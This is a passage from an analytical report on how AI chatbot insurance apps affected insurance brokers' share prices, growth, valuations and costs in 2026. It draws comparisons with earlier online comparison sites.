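| Takes 1% of revenue | 3.3% | Too large |
| Slows growth to 3% for three years | 5% | Too large |
| Slows growth to 3% for seven and a half years | 12% | About right |
| Has a 24% chance of halving the broker's value | 12% | About right |
| Takes 10% of revenue | 33% | Too small |
| Slows growth to 3% for ever | 40% | Too small |

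In the middle of Bank of America's forecast, a broker disrupted by AI grows 3% instead of 5%. That slowdown would justify a much larger fall than the one in WTW's shares if it were permanent, and a smaller fall than WTW's if it ended within a few years.

The disagreement about exposure matters just as much. Gallagher's shares fell by nearly 10%, which at a 30% margin corresponds to a permanent loss of about 3% of revenue. Gallagher estimated that a smaller share of its business was at risk, while Bank of America's range was 10% to 20%. The fall was too large if Gallagher is right and AI does not lower commissions on its other business. If the bank's range applies to Gallagher, the fall was too small unless the company can cut most of the related costs.

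None of this makes a loss of 7% to 12% obviously unreasonable. The way investors spread the selling is harder to defend, because the large brokers' shares did not fall in proportion to their exposure to personal lines.

Some of the analysts were also considering whether broker shares were too cheap before Monday's fall. Meredith recommended brokers partly because he thought growth expectations had already reached their lowest point, and TD Cowen argued that earlier falls had more than allowed for any harm from AI. If the shares were too cheap on Friday, they could be a good purchase on Tuesday even if Monday's news justified a 12% fall.

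### Why later prices don't settle it

Robinson calls the selling a "multi-billion-dollar error" and argues that the shares' recovery confirms the value of brokers' judgement. But the recovery was incomplete three days before Robinson's essay appeared in April, when shares in all six large brokers closed below their 6 February price, by Divine's count.

Even a full recovery would not have shown that the sellers were wrong. In the example with a 24% chance of disaster, there is about a three in four chance that the danger passes and the share price returns from $88 to $100. The sellers would then look mistaken, even though $88 was the right price given what they knew.

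Robinson also has to assume that investors misjudged brokers in February and judged them correctly in April, but the recovery could also have been a misjudgment.

A further decline in broker shares would also be poor evidence that the fall was justified. Shares could decline for reasons unrelated to AI, since falling insurance rates reduce commissions and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. Client retention and commission percentages would be better evidence because falling insurance rates can reduce a broker's revenue without changing either. Retention falls if clients leave for AI-based rivals, and commission percentages fall if insurers use AI to bargain harder.

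## What happened to the brokers' shares and revenue afterwards?

WTW's shares climbed back above their 6 February price in late July, but on 2 October WTW, Aon, Gallagher, Marsh and Brown & Brown were all between 6% and 21% below their prices before the apps made the news. Revenue at Aon, Gallagher and Marsh grew at least as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025, even though commercial insurance rates fell throughout. Investors were paying less for each dollar of the brokers' earnings, and falling rates and fear of AI probably both contributed.

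### Share prices from February to October

WTW's shares had their lowest close of the month on 11 February, but had recovered nearly half of the loss of 9 February by 26 February. The February closes in the table come from Stock Alarm's *Willis Towers Watson Public Limited Company* (2026), the July close from FinancialContent's *Willis Towers Watson Public Limited Company* (2026), and the last two from YCharts' *Willis Towers Watson Plc (WTW)* (2026).

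| Date | WTW's closing price | Change since 6 February |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | $330.04 | |
| 9 February | $290.09 | −12.1% |
| 11 February | $280.09 | −15.1% |
| 26 February | $308.29 | −6.6% |
| 29 April | $290.11 | −12.1% |
| 30 April | $256.20 | −22.4% |
| 30 July | $336.05 | +1.8% |
| 28 August | $343.75 | +4.2% |
| 2 October | $288.61 | −12.6% |

These prices cast doubt on the first-week losses that Ross reported, which were 10.7% for S&P's broker index, 17.9% for Gallagher and 10.9% for WTW. WTW closed at $282.98 on Thursday 12 February, 14.3% below its price on Friday 6 February. Its loss was 10.9% only if measured from a week earlier, 30 January, when it closed at $317.47. Ross's figure for Brown & Brown, a loss of 3.6%, also suggests an earlier starting date, because its shares fell 6.9% on Monday alone and would have had to regain about half of that in three days while the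 wider market was falling. The figures for Gallagher and the index may therefore cover nearly two weeks as well. WTW rose 4% in the week before the apps made the news, and if other brokers rose too, the index fell by more than 10.7% from 6 February.

According to Divine, all six large brokers' shares were still below their 6 February prices on 17 April. MarshBerry's broker index, which had already fallen in 2025, fell another 10.4% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell 8.9% on 9 February alone, so its net loss over the quarter's other days was only about 1.6%.

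The index rose 0.4% in the second quarter. MarshBerry also reports that it lost 14.9% from the start of the year to 30 April, while the S&P 500 gained 5.3%. Together, these figures imply that the index fell about 5% in April and rose almost 6% in May and June. It then gained 6.8% between 30 June and 23 July, which left it about 4% down for the year.

WTW moved much more than the index. Equibles' *WTW · Willis Towers Watson PLC* (2026) lists $242.12 as the stock's lowest close in the year to September. That low must have come between May and July, because as of 1 May the stock had not traded below $246.60 in the past year. By 28 August it had risen 42% from the low.

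Then WTW lost 16% in five weeks, more than it had lost on 9 February. It never fell more than 3.6% in a day, so the slide looks more like a gradual change of opinion than a response to one announcement. The next table compares the brokers' closing prices on 2 October, from YCharts, with those before and after February's fall. For Aon, Marsh and Brown & Brown, we calculated the change since 6 February using the closing price and percentage loss on 9 February.

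| Broker | Close, 9 February | Close, 2 October | Change since 6 February | Change since 9 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | $310.34 | $269.45 | −21% | −13.2% |
| Brown & Brown | $68.67 | $59.91 | −19% | −12.8% |
| Willis Towers Watson | $290.09 | $288.61 | −13% | −0.5% |
| Marsh | $171.14 | $170.06 | −8% | −0.6% |
| Arthur J. Gallagher | $217.79 | $226.11 | −6% | +3.8% |

Eight months later, the share prices of Marsh and WTW were almost unchanged from their close on 9 February, although several analysts had advised buying them that week. Aon's had fallen 13%. Gallagher was the only one of the five brokers whose share price had risen.

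Analysts stayed optimistic about WTW. In early November, 13 of the 19 who covered the company recommended buying its shares, and their average price target was $369.94 (Kearing, 2026, *Willis Towers Watson Public Limited Company (NASDAQ:WTW) Stock Has Consensus Price Target*). That was 28% above the October price. In June, the average target had also been 28% above the price (Mondal, 2026, *Is Willis Towers Watson Stock Underperforming the Dow*). The shares passed the June target within about two months, but by October they had lost roughly two-thirds of their gain since June.

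### WTW's second large fall

WTW's shares fell almost as far on 30 April as they had on 9 February, this time because of its own results. Published figures for the fall range from just under 12% to more than 13%.

The highest figure comes from Weiss Ratings' *Willis Towers Watson Public Limited Company (WTW) Down 13.4%* (2026), which has the share falling from $290.11 to "close at $251.26". That price was probably taken during trading, because Weiss also gives the day's volume as 408,702 shares. This is well below average, which is hard to believe for a full day when the share fell by more than a tenth. MarketBeat's *Willis Towers Watson Public (NASDAQ:WTW) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results* (2026) puts the share at $256.34 the following day, up $0.14, so it must have closed at $256.20 on 30 April. That makes the loss 11.7%, which is also Mondal's figure. *WTW’s broking arm recovers to 5%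 organic growth after Q1 stumble* (Rosanes, 2026) rounds it to 12%.

The April fall was therefore slightly smaller than February's 12.1%, and 9 February remained WTW's worst day since 2008. Just before the April fall, the share price was almost exactly where it had closed on 9 February, so the two falls account for the whole of its 22.4% loss from 6 February to 30 April.

WTW's first-quarter revenue rose 8% to $2.41 billion and its adjusted earnings per share rose 19% to $3.72, more than analysts had forecast (Araullo, 2026, *WTW revenue climbs 8% but organic growth trails broking rivals*). But organic growth disappointed investors. It had halved from 6% to 3% in one quarter, while Aon and Gallagher reported 5%. In Risk & Broking, the segment that arranges insurance, it was about 2%. Lucy Clarke, who runs that segment, told analysts that it had missed its targets for new business. WTW also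 narrowed its forecast for corporate broking and lowered the one for its Career consulting business, which had shrunk by 4%.

On 30 April, WTW's weak quarter and a few cautious forecasts lowered its share price almost as much as the fall on 9 February, when investors had only a story about what AI might do later. This makes February's fall look less extraordinary. February's fall did affect more companies. The other large brokers fell 7% to 10% along with WTW, while Weiss noted that several large companies in the insurance industry held steadier in April.

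The two events may also be connected. Shareholders worry more about a broker missing its new business targets if they already suspect that clients will soon have other ways to buy insurance. WTW's managers did not blame AI but pointed to stiffer price competition, a strong first quarter the year before, and conflict in the Middle East that made clients postpone projects.

Those explanations held up fairly well. WTW's Risk & Broking unit grew 7% in the second quarter. It outgrew the comparable units of WTW's three biggest rivals, according to *WTW's broking arm is growing faster than Aon's, Marsh's and Gallagher's* (Sellers, 2026). WTW's shares rose 6.4% when it reported those results on 30 July. But they had already climbed from about $261 in June to $316 the day before, so most of the recovery came before investors saw the better figures.

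### Organic growth and insurance rates

The table compares the brokers' organic growth with the average change in commercial insurance rates worldwide. MarshBerry collected most of the figures up to the second quarter from the companies' results and published the latest in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Wrap-up* (2026).

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
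| Arthur J. Gallagher | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Marsh | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Willis Towers Watson, whole group | 6% | 3% | 5% | – |
| Willis Towers Watson, Risk & Broking only | – | about 2% | 7% | 5% |
| Brown & Brown | −2.8% | 0.0% | −0.7% | 1.2% |
| Commercial insurance rates | −4% | −5% | −6% | −5% |

The third-quarter figures come from trade press reports of the results. Intelligent Insurer covered Aon in *Aon posts ‘strong’ 6% organic revenue growth in Q3* (2026), Marsh in *Marsh posts 5% underlying growth as reinsurance revenue falls*, and Brown & Brown in *Brown & Brown organic revenue grows 1.2% as Q3 margin narrows*. Recamara (2026) covered Gallagher in *Gallagher’s 5% organic growth looks modest*. Rosanes gives WTW's 5%, which is for Risk & Broking alone and so is not comparable with the group's 5% in the second quarter.

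Companies define organic growth slightly differently. Brown & Brown's −0.7% for the second quarter becomes +0.7% if we include contingent commissions, the bonuses that insurers pay brokers for bringing in enough profitable business. Organic growth can also differ greatly from total growth. Gallagher's revenue rose 24% in the second quarter, mostly through acquisitions. Aon's rose only 3% in the third quarter, half its organic rate. This can happen when a company sells a business or exchange rate changes reduce its reported revenue.

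The rates come from Marsh's quarterly index, as reported in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026), *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026) and, for the third quarter, Hemenway's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, rates fell for the ninth quarter in a row. Property rates fell fastest, though the decline slowed from 12% in the second quarter to 10% in the third, according to Willard's *Global property insurance rates fall 10% in Q3'26 as terms improve* (2026). But rates for casualty insurance, which covers liability for harm to others, rose 2% in the second quarter.

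Suppose a broker earned $100 last year, with $60 from commission that moves with commercial rates and the rest from fixed fees and consulting. If rates fall 5%, it loses $3 before it wins or loses any clients. To report organic growth of 5%, it then needs $8 of new revenue from new clients, existing clients who buy more cover, or its other services. With flat rates, the same $8 would have produced growth of 8%.

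Aon, Gallagher and Marsh were therefore growing faster than their headline figures suggest. New business and demand from data centres had replaced pricing as the source of brokers' growth, according to Rosanes (2026), *Commercial rates fell 5% in Q3. Broker growth matched it. Not evenly*. Much of the data centre construction is for AI, so AI was adding to the brokers' revenue in 2026 while also worrying their shareholders.

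Growth was weakest where rates had fallen most. Brown & Brown said its retail business was held back in the second quarter by falling rates for property exposed to catastrophes and by weaker revenue from a specialty pharmacy business. Marsh's reinsurance revenue fell 6% in the third quarter. After the first quarter, Ryan Specialty cut its 2026 organic growth forecast from high to mid single digits and was assuming rate declines of 25% to 35% in the property lines most exposed to catastrophes.

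None of these figures shows clients leaving brokers for chatbots. The Baldwin Group's Main Street segment is the nearest thing to a direct test, because it sells mainly to households and small businesses and is much closer to Insurify's market than Aon is. Its organic revenue shrank by roughly 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and grew 4% in the second. One segment of one company can't settle the question. Most of the brokers also round their growth to whole percentages, so one that had lost 0.4% of its revenue to AI could report the same growth as before.

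### How valuations changed

If revenue grew and shares fell, investors must have been paying less for the same earnings. Klauber and colleagues calculated in late June that the five large brokers were valued, including debt, at 12 times the EBITDA expected for the coming year, compared with 16 to 17 times at their peak in early 2025 and a ten-year average of 14.

Debt increases shareholders' percentage loss when the multiple falls. For example, a broker with expected EBITDA of $1 billion and $3 billion of debt is worth $16.5 billion at 16.5 times EBITDA, and its shares are worth $13.5 billion. At 12 times, the company is worth $12 billion and the shares $9 billion. The company's value has fallen by 27%, but the shares have fallen by 33% because the debt is still $3 billion. At the lower multiple, EBITDA would have to grow by 37.5% to bring the company back to its old value.

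Klauber and colleagues also compared each broker's value with its expected 2027 EBITDA. Those multiples are a little lower than the average of 12 because profits should be higher by then.

| Broker | Multiple of 2027 EBITDA | Ten-year average | Below average by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur J. Gallagher | 11.5 | 13.6 | 15% |
| Aon | 12.3 | 15.6 | 21% |
| Marsh | 11.4 | 14.8 | 23% |
| Willis Towers Watson | 9.1 | 11.9 | 24% |
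| Brown & Brown | 10.9 | 14.5 | 25% |

Brown & Brown had the largest discount and the weakest growth, at close to zero. But Marsh's discount was almost as large, although Marsh was growing at 4% to 5% a year. A broker's recent growth therefore explains only a small part of its discount, and something else must have lowered the value of all five.

Bank of America's March figure of 15 times EBITDA used EBITDA for the past year, while Klauber and colleagues' June figure used forecasts, which are normally higher and so give a lower multiple. The gap between the two figures therefore does not mean that valuations dropped by a fifth between March and June.

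### Falling rates or fear of AI?

MarshBerry attributes the fall in valuations to the soft market, slower organic growth and worries about AI. The first two overlap, and MarshBerry does not estimate how much of the fall each one caused.

If the average multiple was 16.5 at its peak and 12 in June, it fell by 4.5. The 8.9% fall on 9 February would take about 1.5 off a multiple of 16.5, or about 1.2 if it left the multiple at 12. That day's selling therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the whole decline, and somewhat less after allowing for debt. This rough estimate assumes that fear of AI caused all of that day's losses and that the shares recovered none of them.

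AI may also have lowered brokers' shares on other days. Investors may have been selling them because of AI before anyone had heard of Insurify's app, and MarshBerry found that AI came up often when brokers presented their first-quarter results. But Gallagher and Brown & Brown were already far below their highs on 6 February, before what Goldman Sachs called arguably the first clear AI scare among brokers. Falling rates better explain most of that earlier decline.

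Higher interest rates also push multiples down, whatever happens to insurance or AI. MarshBerry reported in July that inflation had led investors to give up most of their hopes for lower rates in 2026, and that some expected increases. For brokers, the effect is partly offset by the interest they earn on clients' premiums before passing them to insurers. Klauber and colleagues call that income almost pure profit.

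Comparing brokers with insurers would separate the causes better. Falling insurance rates hurt both, since an insurer collects less premium for the same risk, but disintermediation hurts only brokers. If brokers' multiples fell much further than those of commercial insurers between early 2025 and late 2026, and interest rates affected both groups about equally, the extra loss would be a fair first estimate of the effect of AI. That estimate would still need to be adjusted for the brokers' debt and for acquisitions such as Gallagher's purchase of AssuredPartners.

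Buyers of whole companies faced the same soft market and the same news about AI as stock market investors, but they seem to have been less worried. MarshBerry counted 52 acquisitions of specialist insurance intermediaries in the United States in the first half of 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, and described prices as still elevated. However, MarshBerry earns fees from arranging such deals. Specialist firms also handle unusual risks that would be difficult to place through a chatbot, so strong demand for them is weak evidence of the value of an agency that mostly sells car and shop insurance.

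## Have people begun to buy insurance through chatbots?

A few people have. Insurify reported that 5.7% of its new customers in the first half of 2026 had found it through ChatGPT and other AI conversations, and Tuio said in March that about 15% of its new customers came through ChatGPT. Neither company said how many policies it sold this way, and no published figures show that these buyers used to have a broker or agent. Earlier kinds of online comparison took decades to spread, though they lowered American life insurance prices within about two years.

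### Comparison sites for life insurance

A term life policy pays out only if the holder dies within a fixed period, such as five years, so rival policies are similar. A whole life policy lasts until death and builds up savings, which makes rival policies harder to compare. By 1996, several American websites let people enter their age, sex and health and see dozens of prices for term policies within seconds. The sites did not cover whole life policies.

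Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, used that difference to measure the sites' effect on prices. In the full draft that Brown and Goolsbee circulated in 2000, they began with almost 11,000 term policies that Americans bought between 1992 and 1997. The records did not show which buyers had gone online. A separate survey of nearly 100,000 people did show what share of each age group in each state used the internet each year, so Brown and Goolsbee matched that share to each buyer. They then fitted an equation of roughly this form:

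$$\ln p_{igt} = \beta I_{gt} + \gamma X_{igt} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{igt}$$

Here $p_{igt}$ is the price per $1,000 of cover that buyer $i$ in group $g$ paid in year $t$. $I_{gt}$ is the share of the group that was online, set at zero before 1996 because there were hardly any comparison sites. $X_{igt}$ is everything else known about the buyer and the policy, such as age, smoking and the amount of cover. $\delta_t$ accounts for price changes that affected everyone in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{igt}$ is what remains unexplained. A negative $\beta$ means that prices fell faster in groups that took up the internet faster.

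With groups defined by age and state, $\beta$ was about −0.5, so prices were about 5% lower for a group with 10 percentage points more of its members online. The share of people online rose from 15.7% in 1995 to 38.8% in 1997. At that rate, the rise would have lowered prices by about 12%, in the middle of the 8% to 15% that Brown and Goolsbee attribute to the internet.

Whole life policies provide a good check. Term and whole life prices both fell by just under 7% from 1992 to 1995, but over the next two years only term prices dropped sharply. Rising internet use also had no significant effect on term prices before the comparison sites existed. The main weakness is that the data did not identify the insurers, so some buyers may have got lower prices by moving to companies with worse service.

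Almost nobody bought a life insurance policy on the sites themselves. Applicants still had to take a blood test, for example, and complete the purchase with an ordinary seller. Even in 1999, only about 5% of internet users had ever researched life insurance online. Prices had fallen anyway, and where commission is a percentage of the premium, an agent could have kept every customer and still earned about 10% less on new policies. Chatbots could reduce car insurance agents' income in the same way, and counting lost customers would not measure that loss.

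### Comparison sites for car insurance

Confused.com launched the first online comparison site for car insurance in 2002, according to Insurance Post's *Website Review*. In July 2026, Confused.com's chief executive, Steve Dukes, told a House of Lords committee that about 60% of British drivers renew with their existing insurer. About 80% of those who switch buy through a comparison site, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Financial Services Regulation Committee's *The regulation of the consumer insurance market* (2026). On these figures, comparison sites sell about 32% of car policies (80% of the remaining 40%), 24 years after the first one launched.

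Peter Duffy, who runs Moneysupermarket's owner, Mony, told the same hearing that he expected little further growth unless something such as a change to automatic renewals encouraged more people to switch. Mark Bailie of Compare the Market cited an Imperial study that found customers who don't switch pay about 20% more. If most drivers still renew when a ten-minute form could save them that much, a slightly easier form in ChatGPT may not persuade many more to switch, though an AI agent that searches without being asked might.

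British comparison sites also take a share of the premium. Compare the Market earned about £420 million from insurance in its 2025 financial year, or 11% of £3.7 billion in premiums. That is not far below the 15% commission that American agents typically earn, so drivers who went online had mostly replaced one paid intermediary with another.

Insurers were slow to join comparison sites. Bailie said Compare the Market, founded in 2004, took 18 years to persuade Aviva to appear on its site and 20 years to persuade Direct Line.

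Google had the same difficulty in the United States. It had run a comparison service in Britain since 2012, and in March 2015 it began offering car insurance quotes in California through Google Compare. State Farm, Geico, Allstate and Progressive had still not joined when Yerak (2016) reported in *Google to close its car-insurance comparison website, Google Compare* that the service was closing. The president of First Chicago, a small insurer that had joined, described "marginal results".

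Google closed Google Compare in the US and UK on 23 March 2016. A spokesperson told Search Engine Land that people were still searching for the products it compared but revenue was minimal, partly because Google offered the service in so few places (*Google To Shut Down Google Compare Products In US And UK*, 2016). Google could also make money from the same searches by selling advertisements to insurers, and it told its partners it would concentrate on that. Its experience is a good reason not to count all of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users as insurance shoppers.

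American home insurance has moved even more slowly. Meyer Shields estimates that direct sales are still at only 7% or 8%. He told Divine that even car insurance has only three main direct sellers, Progressive, Geico and Allstate. But his estimate of direct sales excludes people who find a policy on a comparison site and buy it through the site's own agency, so it understates how much shopping has moved online.

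### The August version of Insurify's app

Insurify released the second version of its app on 19 August 2026. The February version gave only estimates. In the new one, drivers answer questions about themselves, their car and the cover they want, and get real-time quotes from insurers in the chat. They can ask how much cover they need or how soon an ID card will arrive, then choose a quote. Depending on the insurer, they buy on the insurer's website or through Insurify's agency.

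At launch, this worked in Arizona, Kentucky, Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Ohio, Rhode Island, Utah, Vermont and Wisconsin. About one American in seven lives in those 11 states. Insurify planned to reach more than 40 states by the end of 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have announced any new ones.

One published trial suggests that the new version works. The reviewer for Market Realist's *Can You Actually Buy Car Insurance Through AI?* (2026) got quotes without opening Insurify's website or giving a phone number, and could then buy a policy from the chosen insurer. The quotes showed the deposit, monthly payments and limits on injury claims. However, the article reads much like an advertisement. It praises Insurify's customer ratings and calls its plugin the only one that lets American drivers compare insurance in ChatGPT, although Experian has one too.

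Market Realist also tried chatbots without the plugin. ChatGPT explained types of cover well but had no live prices. Google's Gemini helped find small regional insurers and local independent agencies, so chatbots can also send agents new customers.

### How good are the sales figures?

Insurify says that traffic from ChatGPT grew 151% in the six months after the February launch and that revenue from those visitors grew 212%. It published only the percentages, so the actual traffic and revenue could be large or small. For example, if ChatGPT had been sending it 10,000 visitors a month who brought in $50,000, the same growth would give 25,100 visitors and $156,000 a month, which would be a small business for a national agency.

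Revenue grew faster than traffic, so each visitor from ChatGPT brought in about 24% more than before. These visitors may have arrived better informed and more ready to buy. But insurers were also more eager to find customers online in 2026, which would have raised Insurify's revenue from every source. Revenue at EverQuote, a rival American marketplace, rose 25% in the second quarter, and StockStory's *Why EverQuote (EVER) Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributes this to insurers spending more on online channels.

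Between January and June 2026, 5.7% of Insurify's new customers said they had discovered it by talking to ChatGPT or another AI, compared with only 0.15% in the same months of 2025. The 5.7% includes people who saw Insurify's name in an ordinary ChatGPT answer and never installed the app. The figures also predate the August version, so they can't show whether real-time quotes led more people to buy.

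Tuio gave figures even earlier, about a month after the launch. Its co-founder Juan Garcia told a conference that around 15% of new customers were coming through ChatGPT, and that this traffic converted at about four times the rate of traffic from Google. Insurance Post's *Aviva to launch first UK ChatGPT insurance app* reported the remarks.

If ChatGPT visitors really are four times as likely to buy as other visitors, they would need to be only just over 4% of Tuio's visitors to make up 15% of its customers. Suppose 4% of visitors from ChatGPT buy a policy and 1% of other visitors do. Out of 10,000 visitors, 420 from ChatGPT would buy about 17 policies and the other 9,580 would buy about 96.

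People who click through from ChatGPT to Tuio have already described their home and seen an estimate, so they have done much of their shopping, while many visitors from Google are only starting. The high conversion rate therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT is better at selling. A fairer comparison would start with everyone who asks ChatGPT about home insurance and everyone who searches Google for it.

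Some of Tuio's 15% may also predate the app. When the app launched, its supplier WaniWani said AI was already bringing digital insurers around 20% of their new business, according to Life Insurance International. If that was true of Tuio, people were finding it through chatbots before the app existed, and Garcia's figure shows no increase. WaniWani sells the technology and had a reason to choose a high number, so its claim may be wrong.

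### The companies that followed

By the autumn, comparison sites, insurers and brokers had all followed Insurify and Tuio into ChatGPT.

| Company | Insurance | What users get through ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| EverQuote | Car, United States | Recommended insurers, then a link to an insurer or agency |
| MoneySuperMarket | Car, later home and pet, UK | Quotes for customers who sign in |
| Go Compare | UK price comparison | Its comparison service |
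| Aviva | Home, UK | An initial quote for one Aviva policy |
| Simply Business | Small businesses, UK and United States | Indicative prices |
| APRIL Moto | Motor, France | A quote from its live pricing system |
| Liberty Mutual | Car, seven American states | A personalised quote |
| Plymouth Rock | Home, United States | A quote |
| Kin | Home, United States | A quote that ChatGPT can request for a homeowner |

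Several of these launches came within weeks. MoneySuperMarket announced its app on 20 February, with access to more than 150 providers, according to Business News Wales' *MoneySuperMarket Launches The First UK Financial Services ChatGPT App* (2026). FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds capabilities to ChatGPT insurance app* reports that the company later added home and pet insurance. MoneySuperMarket tells customers that prices are the same in the app and on its website, so customers have no financial reason to prefer ChatGPT. Go Compare called its own app "an exciting first step" in a statement published by FF News.

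EverQuote's app could bring business to human agents. Coverager's *EverQuote launches ChatGPT app for car insurance shopping* says the app connects shoppers to agencies as well as insurers.

Only Simply Business's app is for businesses. According to *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026), a shopkeeper can get an indicative price in the chat but has to continue on Simply Business's platform. But Rosanes writes that customers of the French broker APRIL can complete a purchase "within the same flow". Since OpenAI's rules don't let apps sell insurance inside ChatGPT, the purchase probably includes a step on APRIL's website.

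The clearest difference from the history of comparison sites is that large insurers have joined early. Aviva stayed off Compare the Market for 18 years but announced a ChatGPT app about a month after Tuio's launch. The two decisions carried different risks, because a comparison site shows Aviva's price beside its rivals' prices, while its ChatGPT app shows only its Signature policy, which it sells only directly, and sends the customer to Aviva's website to buy. If other insurers also prefer their own apps, shoppers will still need somebody to compare insurers for them.

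In the United States, Liberty Mutual launched a car insurance app in ChatGPT on 28 May. *Liberty Mutual becomes first major US carrier to offer insurance quotes* (Recamara, 2026) describes it as the first from a major American insurer. If so, none of the four companies missing from Google Compare had one by then. Liberty Mutual's *App in ChatGPT allows users to get an accurate auto insurance quote* (2026) ranks the company seventh among American car insurers and sets the same target as Insurify, more than 40 states by the end of the year. Its first seven states are all among Insurify's 11, which do not include California, Texas, Florida or New York.

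Smaller home insurers joined later. Simpson (2026), in *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes*, covered Plymouth Rock's app in August. Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution in personal lines for the AI-empowered consumer* cites a report of more than 100 insurance apps waiting to go live. The number of apps shows that sellers are interested, but it isn't evidence that people are buying insurance through them, since a company may build an app mainly because its competitors have.

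Users also still have to install these apps. In December, Sten Saar, chief executive of the British motor insurer Zego, called this a "painful process" and advised companies to focus on making themselves easier for AI to find (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Zego's Saar laments 'painful process' of ChatGPT plugins*). His advice fits Insurify's figures, which count customers who found the company in any AI conversation.

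### AI agents that shop for their owners

An AI agent could avoid the installation problem by visiting an insurer's website and asking for a quote itself. The home insurer Kin opened its website to ChatGPT in this way in October, according to *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026). Kin used WebMCP, which lets a website offer its functions to an AI agent, so the agent doesn't have to work out where to click. On 2 December, *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT* (Visavadia, 2026) reported that MoneySuperMarket would bring its comparisons to OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

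Insurify has been more selective. On 23 September, Insurify (2026) announced that it had blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from its marketplace. It may have had a commercial motive. If people let Muse collect and compare quotes, Insurify would obtain the prices while Meta kept the relationship with the customer. Brokers' shareholders had feared much the same thing in February. Insurify may also have worried about privacy or licensing.

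Bailie told the Lords committee that general AI models were not safe for financial decisions, and that Compare the Market's tests of them had produced dramatically different outcomes. He also said the company would have its own AI-compatible service within six months, so he was criticising competitors. Still, his objection is reasonable for a chatbot that answers from its training data or web pages, though much weaker for one that passes on a quote from an insurer's pricing system.

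### Willingness to try

The research firm GlobalData asked 4,010 British adults in late 2025 how they would feel about receiving an insurance quote from a chatbot. Insurance Times reports that 42% would be comfortable (12.8% very comfortable), 33.6% would be uncomfortable and 24.5% were neutral. The question was hypothetical for most of them, because they could not yet have tried an insurance app in ChatGPT.

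People can also be comfortable getting a quote without being ready to buy. A quote is free and carries no obligation, and even Compare the Market, a site that people already know, sells only about one policy for every four quotes. Lord Hollick, who chaired the Lords hearing, said he had asked an AI for an insurance quote and found its questions impressive. He admitted that he had understated his age, so the quote would not have been much use to him.

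### Customers from websites or from brokers?

Insurify's published figures do not distinguish between ChatGPT customers who used to find Insurify through Google and those who left another agent. A driver who once bought a policy from Insurify after a Google search might now buy the same policy through ChatGPT. Insurify's revenue from ChatGPT would rise, but its total revenue would not change and no other agent would lose anything. If a driver left a local agent to buy through the app, that agent would lose a commission.

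In Britain, about 80% of people who switch insurers already use comparison sites, so most chatbot customers probably come from those sites. Investors seem to have thought so too. Shares in Mony fell to a 13-year low in February over fears that people would ask chatbots instead, and recovered only about 1.6% on the morning after it announced its own app, according to City AM's *Money Supermarket integrates with ChatGPT in battle to fend off AI threat*.

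American agents have more business to lose, because buying home insurance through an agent is still more common in the United States. But Insurify, EverQuote and Kin all sold or marketed insurance online before ChatGPT had apps, and the people most likely to try a chatbot are probably those who were already willing to shop on a website.

Insurers that sell both directly and through agents could answer much of this question. Progressive, for example, could count how many customers cancel a policy bought through an agent and return through a chatbot. Other insurers could ask new customers who sold them their last policy. Many already ask for the previous insurer on their application forms, but its name doesn't show whether the customer bought the policy on its website or from one of thousands of agents.

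Independent agencies could also use Brown and Goolsbee's approach. Real-time quotes reached 11 states in August 2026, so the other states can serve as a comparison. Suppose agencies' retention of car insurance customers fell from 90% to 87% over the following year in the 11 states, and from 90% to 89% elsewhere. The general decline would explain one point, and the app might explain the other two. Large commercial policies could serve as a check, as whole life policies did in the original study. If retention of those policies also fell by an extra two points in the 11 states, something other than a car insurance app would have to be the cause.

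The test could not easily separate the effects of the two apps, because Liberty Mutual was already giving quotes in seven of the 11 states by May. Normal yearly changes would also hide the loss if chatbots took only 0.2% of agents' customers.

Retention rates only measure whether agents keep the customers they already have, so they miss a 20-year-old who buys a first car policy through ChatGPT. To detect such buyers, insurers would have to publish the share of first-time customers who come through agents, by age, and compare it with earlier years.

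## How is AI changing the brokers' own costs and jobs?

AI has made some of the brokers' paperwork much faster, but they expect most of the cost savings in 2027 or later. William Blair estimates that AI and more centralised offices could raise the large brokers' operating margin (profit as a percentage of revenue) from about 30% to between 35% and 38% within 5 to 10 years. Brokers would then need fewer service and administrative staff than they otherwise would, and they may have to share the savings with clients and their own salespeople.

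Klauber and colleagues, who made the estimate, think AI will help large brokers, while investors expect it to hurt them. They think investors overestimate the risk that clients will stop using brokers and underestimate how much AI can lower a broker's costs.

### Three layers of cost

Klauber and colleagues divide a large broker's costs into three layers. Client-facing staff win business, advise clients and lead negotiations with insurers. They cost about 28% of revenue, and much of their pay rises with sales. Service staff cost about 30% and handle the work behind each account, such as completing applications, analysing risks, sending invoices and pursuing claims. Administration, which includes finance, personnel, computer systems and offices, costs about 13%.

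They expect AI to save 1% to 5% of the cost of client-facing staff, because each person could look after more clients. The savings are larger in service, at 10% to 15%, and in administration, at 15% to 20%. All of these allow for the cost of the AI itself. Multiplying each layer's cost by its saving gives the gain in margin:

| Layer | Cost per $100 of revenue | Saving | Gain in margin, percentage points |
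|---|---|---|---|
| Client-facing staff | $27.50 | 1% to 5% | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Service staff | $30.00 | 10% to 15% | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| Administration | $12.50 | 15% to 20% | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Total | $70.00 | | 5.2 to 8.4 |

The table uses $27.50 and $12.50 because the rounded figures of 28% and 13% don't quite reproduce the published results. More than half of the gain comes from service staff, whose work is expensive and repetitive.

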